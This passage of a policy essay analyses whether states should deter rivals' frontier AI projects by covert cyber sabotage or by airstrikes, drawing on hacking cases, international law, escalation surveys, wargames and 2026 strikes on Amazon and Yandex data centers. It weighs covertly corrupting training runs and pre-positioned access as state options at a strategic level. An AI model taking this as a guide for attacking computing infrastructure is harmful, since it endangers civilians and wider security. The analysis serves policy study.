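The United States has reportedly made similar preparations. In 2016 the *New York Times* described Nitro Zeus, a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if the nuclear dispute led to war. The preparations reportedly included implants in Iranian networks, and Washington shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal. In June 2019 the newspaper reported that American hackers had put potentially crippling code into Russia's power grid, partly as a warning and partly to be ready for a major conflict. President Trump said the story was untrue. Both accounts rely on testimony, mostly from unnamed officials, and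 nobody has published the code. If the officials are right, the purpose of these operations is clearer than that of Volt Typhoon, because people on the attackers' own side described it.

The most recent large case looks more like spying. In August 2026 the FBI and the Justice Department seized internet domains linked to years of Chinese hacking aimed at critical infrastructure (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). A Chinese company ran two platforms for the country's security ministry and army, one that scanned the internet for vulnerable machines and another that hid where the hackers' traffic came from. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* lists the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA among the targets. According to the Daily Observer (2026), the hackers failed to get into NASA's networks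 in 2019 but broke into three Energy Department laboratories in September 2024.

Uren describes the platforms as tools for espionage. The FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) adds defence companies and communications to the list of targets. A saboteur might choose these too, but a spy would want them anyway, so the case is weak evidence of planned sabotage. It does show how a state can prepare without holding access everywhere. The scanning platform had stored nearly a decade of results in a database, so the hackers could quickly pick out targets whenever someone discovered a new flaw. Losing any one route therefore matters less.

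### What exposure changed

Defenders can remove planted code in bulk once they know what to look for. The Justice Department announced one operation that deleted a Chinese group's malware from more than 4,200 American computers. In another, the FBI disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices despite the hackers' attempt to stop it, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

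Such a network, called a botnet, mainly helps hackers hide where they are, so dismantling it does not remove them from networks they have already entered. Uren's dates show that botnets can last for years. One that Volt Typhoon used had been active for at least 22 months when US authorities disrupted it in December 2023, and the network of 200,000 devices had lasted more than four years. Undiscovered botnets may last longer.

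There is little evidence that exposure changed the hackers' aims. After the 2023 operation, a sister network more than doubled in size. In April 2026 the US cyber security agency and its foreign partners warned that groups such as Volt Typhoon were still using hijacked devices (Bloomberg Government, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026). Defenders have changed their behaviour more visibly. An American programme urges owners of critical infrastructure to prepare to isolate their systems and recover from an attack, according to the Washington Times. Such preparation would reduce what planted access could achieve, even where nobody finds it.

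### Whether hidden access gives leverage

The commitment problem also applies to hidden access, which can deter an adversary only once they know about it, at which point they can start removing it. Nitro Zeus could hardly have influenced Iran's leaders unless they knew or suspected that it existed. Lonergan and Poznansky see the same difficulty in proposals for the United States to deter China by threatening equivalent disruption, because Washington would first have to signal credibly what it could do.

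Volt Typhoon may be a partial exception. American officials publicised the access but could not be sure they had found all of it, so some of the fear could remain after the clean-up. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the break-ins to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an admission and a warning. If they were right, China tried to use the exposed access as leverage, but there is no public sign that Washington changed its policy on Taiwan. Lonergan and Poznansky think attacks on civilian infrastructure could just as plausibly strengthen American support for a forceful response.

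The record with Russia is just as unclear. National security officials told the *New York Times* in 2019 that they had no security concerns about its story on the Russian grid, which the newspaper took as a possible sign that the United States wanted Russia to notice. The following year, Russian hackers got into several US government agencies through SolarWinds, a software supplier. Because that was espionage, it does not prove that a warning about power grids had failed. Lonergan and Poznansky note that the United States accused Russia in 2018 of getting into its energy, nuclear and water systems. As of early 2025, Russia did not seem to have used that access for sabotage, even after it invaded Ukraine. American threats may have deterred it, but it may also have lost the access or seen no advantage in using it.

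A victim that finds an intruder usually cannot tell whether the intruder came to steal or to prepare an attack. Hollis and van Benthem (2021), in *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations*, explain that spying and sabotage require the same access. CERT-EU, the European Union's cyber security service, puts "cyberespionage & prepositioning" under one heading in its briefings.

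Spying would be harder to tell from preparation for sabotage at an AI laboratory than at a water company. The agencies that investigated Volt Typhoon could reason that a small utility has little a spy would want, but almost everything in an AI laboratory is worth stealing. MAIM also relies on states spying on one another's projects to track their progress. A developer that found a foreign intruder in its cluster might be seeing routine monitoring or the first stage of an attack, and the intruder's government might not have decided whether to attack.

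### When planted access is a threat of force

Rule 70 of the second Tallinn Manual applies the UN Charter's ban on threats of force to cyber operations. Under the main conditions that Hollis and van Benthem set out, the threat must be credible and the threatened act must be an unlawful use of force, so a state may threaten to defend itself. The threat can be explicit, such as an ultimatum, or implicit in what a state does.

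Under the manual's commentary, a threat must be communicated. Developing a cyber weapon is not a threat under this rule, even if it frightens other states, because the owner has not communicated when it would use the weapon. If the owner's leader announces that the weapon will be used against a particular country, that can be an unlawful threat even without a demand.

Planted access that its owner wants to keep secret therefore usually falls outside Rule 70. *Cyber-rattling* (2024), a law article on this question, concludes that states are unlikely to communicate pre-positioning precisely enough for it to count as a threat of force. Hollis and van Benthem are more open to treating it as one. Investigators of the 2008 war in Georgia treated military activity as threatening if, among other things, it was unusual, suspiciously timed and easy to link to a foreign policy message. Hollis and van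 Benthem suggest that similar signs could matter in cyberspace, and point out that planted code is already inside the victim's territory, unlike troops massing outside the border.

Suppose State B has secret access to the cooling controls of State A's training cluster. While State B says nothing, it is probably not making a threat of force, although France would regard the break-in as a violation of sovereignty. If State B tells State A to stop training or lose its chips, it probably breaches Article 2(4), since destroying the chips would be a use of force and State B has no obvious claim to self-defence. If State B threatens only to pause the run for two weeks, it is probably not making a threat of force under Rule 70, because most governments would not call the pause force. The message could still be unlawful intervention if State A is legally free to train the model. State B therefore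 takes on more legal risk when it makes the threat that could deter State A.

Some lawyers want stricter rules for access that has been planted but not yet used. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) argues that the law of war pays too little attention to what states prepare in peacetime. *From Silent Infiltration to Strategic Risk* (Iheuwa, 2025) compares hidden access to a bomb discovered inside a power plant, and proposes treating any hack of nuclear command systems, national power grids or water purification plants as a use of force, even if it does no immediate damage.

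The comparison is imperfect because hidden access may only ever be used for spying, whereas a bomb has no peaceful use. Iheuwa accepts that a victim could blame the wrong state and suggests requiring independent technical verification or agreement among allies first. He also wants to keep the list of protected systems short so that ordinary spying does not count as a use of force. AI training clusters are not on the list, and adding them would increase the legal risk of the spying that MAIM depends on.

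## What conflict data, wargames and surveys show about escalation

Much of the case for sabotage over airstrikes depends on victims responding less violently to hacking than to bombing. Researchers who have studied this through records of past operations, surveys and wargames mostly agree that cyber operations seldom lead to war. But almost none of their evidence concerns AI projects, and the historical records contain no crisis between equally matched nuclear powers.

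### Records of past operations

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled a dataset of cyber operations between rival states (pairs with a long history of hostility). A version covering 2000 to 2016 lists 272 major operations, of which 148 were espionage, 89 disrupted a service, and 35 damaged or destroyed the target's systems. Their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018) found that only about one operation in 20 won a concession, and that cyber operations between rivals were not correlated with escalation to a crisis or war. Valeriano and Jensen, writing for the Cato Institute, see most cyber conflict as covert operations that states use to manage escalation.

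Even a record with no wars in it leaves room for some risk. If none of *n* operations led to war, the highest risk per operation that is reasonably consistent with the record is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

*p* is about 1 percent for all 272 operations and about 8 percent for the 35 that damaged or destroyed systems, which most resemble sabotage of an AI project. The true risk is probably much lower, but 35 cases are too few to rule out a danger that would worry any government facing a nuclear-armed rival.

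Fischerkeller (2021), a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, raises a more basic objection in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* Scholars define a crisis by a threat to something a state values highly, little time to respond and a raised chance of fighting. He found that none of the disputes in the cyber dataset included a crisis, compared with 23 percent of those in a standard dataset of military disputes. The cyber data therefore cover everyday competition, and he agrees that cyber operations have not escalated under those conditions. He also points out that no state has experience using them in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

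Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, compared the timing of cyberattacks and physical violence in Ukraine, with additional data from Syria, and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* found more Russian cyberattacks during the later, larger war, but no all-out cyber campaign against Ukraine or its Western backers. These results are some evidence that hacking doesn't routinely intensify wars. They are little help in judging whether sabotage could start one, because the two sides were already fighting.

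### Surveys about retaliation

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans care about how an attack is carried out or only about the harm it does. A firebreak here is a line that conflicts tend not to cross.

In a survey by Kreps and Schneider, each respondent read one of nine scenarios about an attack on an American power plant, according to slides from NSI (2018). The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic harm, deaths or nuclear fallout. Kreps and Schneider write in Good Authority that they recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent supported responding with airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear.

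This supports the idea that hacking provokes less retaliation than bombing, but two in five respondents would still have bombed the attacker after a cyberattack. If the nine groups were of equal size, about 120 people read each scenario, so the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Kreps and Schneider also found less support for retaliation after cyberattacks in general, so the evidence for some difference is stronger than this one comparison suggests.

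Later surveys disagree about how much the harm matters:

- Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, found strong support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. What mattered most was its covertness, meaning how certain the attribution was and when it came.
- Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans favour responding in kind but become more willing to escalate as damage and deaths increase.
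- Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, ran experiments with 2,028 people in several countries and found strong support for retaliation only when a cyberattack killed people.

If deaths matter as much as the last of these studies suggests, the public might react mildly to a ruined training run but more strongly to an attack that also blacked out a hospital.

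Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) challenge the firebreak idea most directly, in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*. They asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to imagine an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no stated sponsor. The cadets then chose a response, such as a physical attack, a cyber operation, sanctions or nothing. They were more likely to escalate after deniable attacks than after open ones, but they chose less intense responses.

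The first half of that result partly reflects how escalation is defined. Sukin and Hedgecock rank a deniable attack lower on the escalation ladder than an open one with the same casualties. Responding to a cyberattack with a physical attack therefore counts as escalation, while the same response to an armed attack may only match it. A cadet who wanted the same response to both would seem more escalatory after the cyberattack. The second half is more useful for judging AI sabotage because it suggests that secrecy softens retaliation without preventing it.

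Sukin and Hedgecock chose Iran partly because it has no nuclear weapons, and they say a stronger opponent might have biased the answers toward limited retaliation. So American officers might be more cautious if the suspected saboteur were China. Earlier research found that cadets are more hawkish than civilians, so the public might choose milder responses than the cadets did.

### Wargames

Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons in a Crisis* analyses six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. The games put 150 to 200 American officials and experts in a crisis and let them use any instrument of national power. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional attacks had begun, and many feared that hacking could "lead to nuclear war". Yet no American team retaliated for the cyberattacks it suffered, even though the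 organisers told players who was responsible. The players seem to have expected a rival to react much more strongly to hacking than they did themselves.

In the sixth game, a leader unusually willing to take risks used cyberattacks early and followed them with a large conventional offensive. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that the outcome can depend heavily on who is in charge.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a more controlled game with 580 players in 115 teams (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equal rival. Some teams had a hack that would probably block the rival's nuclear launches for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the rival had the same kind of hack against them. The teams wrote plans for a milder crisis and then for a severe one, in which the rival had invaded.

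| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, milder crisis | Used the hack, severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hack, no weakness of its own | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| A hack and a weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A weakness, no hack | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

In the game, teams that had a hack were more dangerous than teams that feared one, although many scholars had expected the fear of being hacked to push states to fire first. In the severe crisis, 43 teams planned to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on the hack, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Many players called hacking a "less escalatory option" because it was covert. Just over 30 percent of the teams without a hack included one in their plans anyway.

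Teams with only a weakness were generally more cautious about nuclear weapons. But some vulnerable teams planned to let lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons, so that a hack could not prevent retaliation. Such arrangements make an accidental launch more likely.

The nuclear results come from only about ten teams. The game also had no opposing team, so it shows what people would plan but not how the other side would respond. Its clearest lesson for AI sabotage is that a government with secret access to a rival's cluster might overestimate what the access could do, and take risks elsewhere that it would otherwise have avoided.

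These players were much more willing to use cyberattacks than those at the Naval War College, perhaps because the organisers had given many of them a powerful cyberattack and told them it would probably work. How often players use cyberattacks seems to depend heavily on how the organisers describe the attacks.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) used a game called Tantalus to study threats. Players chose an action, received threats from other players and could then change their minds before acting. This made it possible to see when a threat had stopped an attack, which is almost impossible to observe in real life. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats deterred cyberattacks about as well as they deterred conventional attacks. But players rarely tried to deter cyberattacks, as if they considered them inevitable.

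Booth and Reddie also found that threats to respond with a cyberattack changed players' minds less often than nuclear threats did. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to deter an AI project by threatening to hack it. However, they do not compare cyber threats with conventional ones, a comparison that would be more relevant to the choice between sabotage and airstrikes.

No published series of wargames from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often states escalate after other states sabotage their AI projects. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about an AI emergency, but the players all advised the US government on its response. In one informal tabletop exercise, set about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence, conventional missiles destroyed data centers and much of the world's computing power, but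 a single game cannot show how likely that outcome is.

### Why AI projects may be different

The targets in the historical data were rarely things a government thought its survival depended on. Iran cared a great deal about Natanz, but Stuxnet did not threaten to leave the country permanently at another state's mercy. Leaders who accept the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* might believe that losing their leading AI project would leave them in that position. They might then retaliate in a way that no state has for a blackout or a stolen database.

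The known cases are also a selected sample, because attackers tend to choose operations they expect to get away with and may cancel those that look likely to start a war. Schneider mentions a report that some officials in the Obama administration argued against a cyberattack because the United States was so vulnerable to one. If such caution is common, an operation that states have avoided until now may be riskier than the fairly safe ones they chose to carry out. Undiscovered operations are missing too, although a victim that doesn't know about an attack has no reason to retaliate.

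Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. Hacking can relieve pressure in calmer times by giving states an option short of fighting, but it may make war more likely in an acute crisis. An AI race could move from relative calm to acute crisis within months, and rivals would be most tempted to attack when the leading project was close to success.

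Fischerkeller gives two reasons why sabotage might be riskier in a crisis. States are more likely to see an accident as deliberate when they already fear an attack, so an ordinary training failure during a standoff over Taiwan could look like sabotage. A reversible attack may also suggest that the attacker lacks resolve and wants a way out, which could encourage the other side to push harder. The second point is a deduction from Cold War bargaining theories, and nobody has tested it on cyber operations in a real crisis.

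He also disputes the claim that cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis, which Jensen and Valeriano make in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). In their simulations and surveys, participants said whether they wanted to escalate before seeing any options, and the researchers had already decided which options counted as de-escalatory. At most, this shows that people who want to calm a crisis often choose cyber options. Jensen and Valeriano acknowledge that the other side might see those moves as aggressive.

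Wargame players and survey respondents face different pressures from leaders in a crisis. They may be bolder than a president would be, because they risk nothing by ordering an airstrike. But they may also be calmer, because they don't face angry voters, generals demanding action, or the fear of losing power. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### What would count as evidence of a difference

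Researchers could test whether people treat AI sabotage differently by surveying them about the same attack, with the same cost and no deaths, on either a frontier AI cluster or an ordinary commercial data center. They could also tell only some respondents that the AI project was expected to decide which country would dominate militarily. If support for airstrikes rose by ten points or more when the target was the AI cluster, the older surveys would be a poor guide to how people would respond to AI sabotage. Detecting a ten-point difference reliably would take nearly 400 people per version, about three times as many as read each of Kreps and Schneider's scenarios.

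A wargame would be more informative if experienced officials played both sides and the victim did not know at first whether its training run had failed by accident. Researchers could compare how often teams used force after sabotage and after an airstrike that caused the same delay. If teams used force equally often in both cases, the argument that sabotage is safer would be much weaker.

If a government responded to the sabotage of an AI cluster with military force, after responding to similar damage in other industries with sanctions or criminal charges, that would be the clearest evidence outside experiments that attacks on AI infrastructure carry a greater risk of escalation. A declared policy of doing so would be weaker evidence, because governments have reasons to exaggerate how strongly they would respond.

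## Whether sabotage is more credible than airstrikes

Sabotage may provoke less retaliation than bombing, but a threat of sabotage is useless unless the rival believes it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Supporters of MAIM would rather start with cyber sabotage of the datacenter's computers. Debate about their proposal tends to confuse three questions: which attack a leader would more readily order, which threat a rival would more readily believe, and which attack would delay the rival's project longer.

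### The case for threatening sabotage

The case for sabotage is that it should cost less than bombing, kill fewer people, and be easier to repeat and to order. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, focus on how easily a government could order it. Military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' computer systems, so a government would not need a crisis to start preparing one against a data center. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect such attacks to become more acceptable as governments realise how dangerous a rival's superintelligence could be.

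Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that the threat of sabotage works even if nobody can trace the attack, because MAIM relies on stopping the project rather than punishing anyone afterwards. This is partly right. A government might hesitate to fund a giant training run if such runs kept failing, whoever was responsible. But it would have a reason to respect a limit on training runs only if runs within the limit failed less often.

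The claim about cost is weaker. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and based on public data it caused a delay of four months at most. A long-range drone costs a tiny fraction of that, so the main drawback of an airstrike is the war it might start. Sabotage isn't always easier to repeat either, because a developer who finds the hackers can shut them out but can't move a data center to avoid a drone. Sabotage would probably kill fewer people, provided the attack stayed inside the cluster.

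### The observability problem

A government has to know that a rival's project is dangerous before it can sensibly attack it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can know this. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which leave little physical evidence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them, partly because DeepSeek had needed much less computing power than its American competitors.

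Sabotaging a harmless project or missing a dangerous one could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. Arnold also worries that if a breakthrough could come within days, each side might attack early for fear that the other was about to do the same.

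Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but attribute them to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed inspections would at least give those governments better information. They also note that most forecasts expect automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. This answers the worry about speed better than the worry about false alarms, since MAIM encourages governments to act on uncertain information even if it doesn't create the uncertainty.

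This problem affects the choice between hacking and bombing in a way that neither side discusses. Let *P* be the chance that a suspicious project really is dangerous, *B* the harm that stopping it would prevent if so, and *E* the cost of attacking a harmless project by mistake. Attacking makes sense if

*P* × *B* > (1 − *P*) × *E*,

which means that *P* must be greater than *E* / (*E* + *B*). Suppose *B* is 100 for either method, and a mistaken airstrike would also cost 100. The government should then be at least 50 percent sure before it bombs. If a mistaken act of sabotage would cost only 10, it needs to be only 9 percent sure. Sabotage does less harm when the intelligence is wrong, but for the same reason leaders might order it on much weaker evidence. That would weaken any assurance that a project within the limit is safe.

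### Whether the saboteur would be deterred

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, building partly on work by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim knows who launched it and can almost certainly hit back. AI progress is gradual, so there is no obvious moment to respond. The response might also fail, and developers could rebuild a wrecked data center or move the work elsewhere.

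Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these contrasts miss the point because MAIM is not a form of retaliation. A government sabotages a project to stop it, as it might bomb a reactor, so it doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. This is a fair answer to the nuclear comparison, but it doesn't address another of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, that the target's own threats could deter the saboteur. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then decide that living with an American lead was safer than sabotaging an American project.

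Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat, but as evidence that deterrence can work without a precise red line, since no rival seems keen to find out how bad a cyberattack would have to be to trigger retaliation. But if such vague threats work, they would also protect American AI projects from sabotage. Deniability gives a saboteur some protection from retaliation, though relying on never being found out would be a very large risk.

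### Delay or denial

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence. The forbidden act must cross a red line that the other side can monitor and communicate clearly. The other side must have both the capability and the will to carry out its threat, the threatened harm must outweigh the gains from crossing the line, and the target must respond to incentives. MIRI thinks MAIM falls short on most of these conditions, and it mainly objects that sabotage delays a project without preventing it. A developer can go back to a clean checkpoint, and damage to some of the chips leaves the rest working. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace. MIRI admits that it ran only a few games, but the engineering record also suggests that sabotage delays projects without stopping them.

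*Superintelligence Strategy*'s proposal to use threats to win inspections is also circular. A government needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but it can demand them only by threatening an attack that depends on already knowing this. MIRI suggests moving the line back to chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are much easier to monitor. This would leave governments more time to act, but it would also oblige them to attack facilities where nothing dangerous had yet happened, which might be even harder to carry out or defend in public.

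Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival that cannot be deterred. The rival would have to spend money on protection, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. These are real benefits, but they amount to slowing a project down, which is a more modest aim than deterring it.

The RAND researchers make a related objection that seems harder to answer. A government that gives in loses its project, and a government that suffers a successful attack also loses its project, so it may as well carry on and hope. Let *V* be what the finished project would be worth, *C* the cost of finishing it, and *p* the chance that an attack ends it. The government carries on if

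(1 − *p*) × *V* > *C*.

With *V* at $10 billion and *C* at $8 billion, as in the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of losing the project is enough to deter it. But *Superintelligence Strategy* says the prize is dominance over every other state. If leaders valued that at $1 trillion and the cost of finishing was still $8 billion, the chance of losing the project would have to exceed 99.2 percent. No sabotage in the public record comes near that. A larger prize gives rivals more reason to sabotage a project, but it also makes the project harder to deter by threatening only the project itself.

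Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would pursue superintelligence at all costs if it expected steadily stronger responses. They may be right, since the calculation leaves out leaders' fear of war. But in that case the deterrent is the threat of later responses, including missiles, and the sabotage mainly serves as a warning of them.

### Hardened projects

Sabotage could also become harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that leading projects will probably improve their security and may use large numbers of AI systems to fix software flaws. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend on missiles alone. A government might then risk nuclear war by firing on a data center that it wrongly believed was training the most advanced model, perhaps because its rival had hidden the real site. They add that this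 might happen even if only one frightened state had good missiles but poor hackers.

Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also expect competition to discourage hardening, because security takes time and money that developers would rather spend on research. But security that keeps out thieves will usually keep out saboteurs too, and developers have good reasons unrelated to MAIM to protect model weights from theft.

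Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, since a race to build AI could also end in nuclear war. But they expect deterrence to work only for a while. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may be able to train dangerous models without a big data center, which would leave no obvious target to hack or bomb.

### What bombing did to Iran's nuclear programme

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, and Iran is the best-known case of a state hit by both sabotage and airstrikes. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. From the first week, officials disagreed about how long the attacks had delayed the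 programme. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported the first leaked assessment, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* records the responses to it.

| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early report | June 2025 | A setback of a few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 25, 2025 | A setback of "many years" |
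| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | June 2025 | "Years" to rebuild the three main sites |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 29, 2025 | Enrichment could resume in a "matter of months" |
| Pentagon | July 2, 2025 | A setback of one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies, according to unnamed sources | Reported May 2026 | Nine to twelve months to build a bomb, up from three to six before the strikes |

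The speakers were partly measuring different things, as with Stuxnet. Rebuilding three plants could take years even if Iran could start enriching again elsewhere within months. Some speakers also had reasons to make the attack sound decisive, and Middle East Eye's *US strikes degraded Iran nuclear programme by up to two years* (2025) notes that the Pentagon offered no evidence for its figure. The last row is the most useful because it compares the same measure before and after the strikes, and it implies a delay of about six months.

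That is surprisingly little for attacks that destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges. The main reason is probably that Iran had already produced much of what it needed. Inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to bomb grade. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* treats the fate of this stockpile and of Iran's underground facilities as central to how long the setback would last. An AI developer with a copy of its model weights stored in another building would be in a similar position, and weights are much easier to move than uranium.

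Despite further bombing in 2026, US intelligence still thought in May that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year. In August, experts cited in ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might have enough enriched uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs.

The airstrikes also made Iran's programme harder to watch. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Natanz throughout the Stuxnet attacks. Murphy's *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (2026) reports that a year after the 2025 bombing, Iran had still not told the agency what had happened to the sites or the uranium. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that inspectors had been unable to visit the bombed facilities. Arnold's problem therefore gets worse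 after an airstrike. Sabotage can also make a project harder to watch, though to a lesser degree, because hackers who use their access to attack it may lose that access.

### Strikes on Amazon and Yandex

The attacks on data centers in 2026 give a better idea of what bombs do to computers. Fortune (2026) reported that Iranian drones damaged the buildings at Amazon's sites in the Gulf and cut their power, and that fire suppression systems caused water damage. Cloud companies divide each region into zones that are supposed to back one another up. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates at once, so backup plans that assumed the loss of only one zone failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

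Six months later, Amazon had written off some data and was still trying to recover other data in two Emirati zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon was also still replacing equipment and had no date for restoring service. Most customers were offline for far less time than the buildings were.

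Yandex lost more capacity but recovered most of its data faster. Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centers in four days and shut two of them completely. Its emergency drills had assumed the loss of only one. The company told cloud customers to rent capacity from its competitors. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that a month later, engineers had restored access to 97.16 percent of customers' data and the rest was unrecoverable. Yandex said that customers with automatic backups had lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026).

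Damaged equipment was slower to replace. An industry source thought replacements could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). By November Yandex had opened new cloud sites at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

Cloud customers can move their work more easily than the developer of a frontier model could. A shop can run its website on a few rented machines in another city, but few other data centers could host a training run that needs 100,000 chips. An airstrike on a frontier cluster might therefore delay training for much longer than the Amazon strikes delayed most customers, unless the developer owned a second cluster of similar size.

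The Yandex strikes also affected people far from the buildings. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that the strikes interrupted payments, news sites and glucose monitoring services used by people with diabetes. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centers in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. This would protect neighbours from explosions, but people who depend on the data centers' services could still lose them.

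None of these attacks enforced a limit on AI, and nobody demanded that Amazon or Yandex stop training a model. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, and Kyiv called its strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. The attackers were also already at war, so their willingness to strike is weak evidence of what the United States or China would do in peacetime. This is true even of Ukraine's attacks on data centers in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, because the two had been fighting for years.

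The strikes may still have influenced where companies build. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Stargate AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, which Iran has threatened by name, is under review. It also reports that Iran's security chief threatened data centers again in October. The Emirates are also considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A credible threat of bombing can apparently change an AI project's plans, though here it seems to encourage better protection or a different site more than restraint.

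### The two tools compared

The table assumes that a state attacks a rival's frontier training cluster in peacetime. The sabotage delays come from the earlier worked examples and the airstrike delays come from cases in the Gulf and Russia, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | Covert cyber sabotage | Airstrike |
|---|---|---|
| Likely delay | Minutes or hours for a crash; one to ten weeks for hidden corruption; months if it wrecks scarce equipment | Weeks on Yandex's account; over six months at Amazon's sites; perhaps years if the owner cannot replace the chips |
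| Certainty of effect | Low, and the attacker may never find out | High for the building, much lower for the project |
| Visibility | Hidden at first, perhaps for good | Obvious at once |
| Civilian harm | Small if it stays in the cluster; large if it spreads through suppliers or the power grid | Possible deaths at the site; wide disruption if the site also serves the public |
| Legal exposure | Probably not a use of force if nothing breaks, but may be unlawful on other grounds | A use of force and probably an armed attack |
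| Repeatability | Uncertain, since discovery may close the way in | Good against a fixed site with weak air defences; poor once the project has moved or gone underground |
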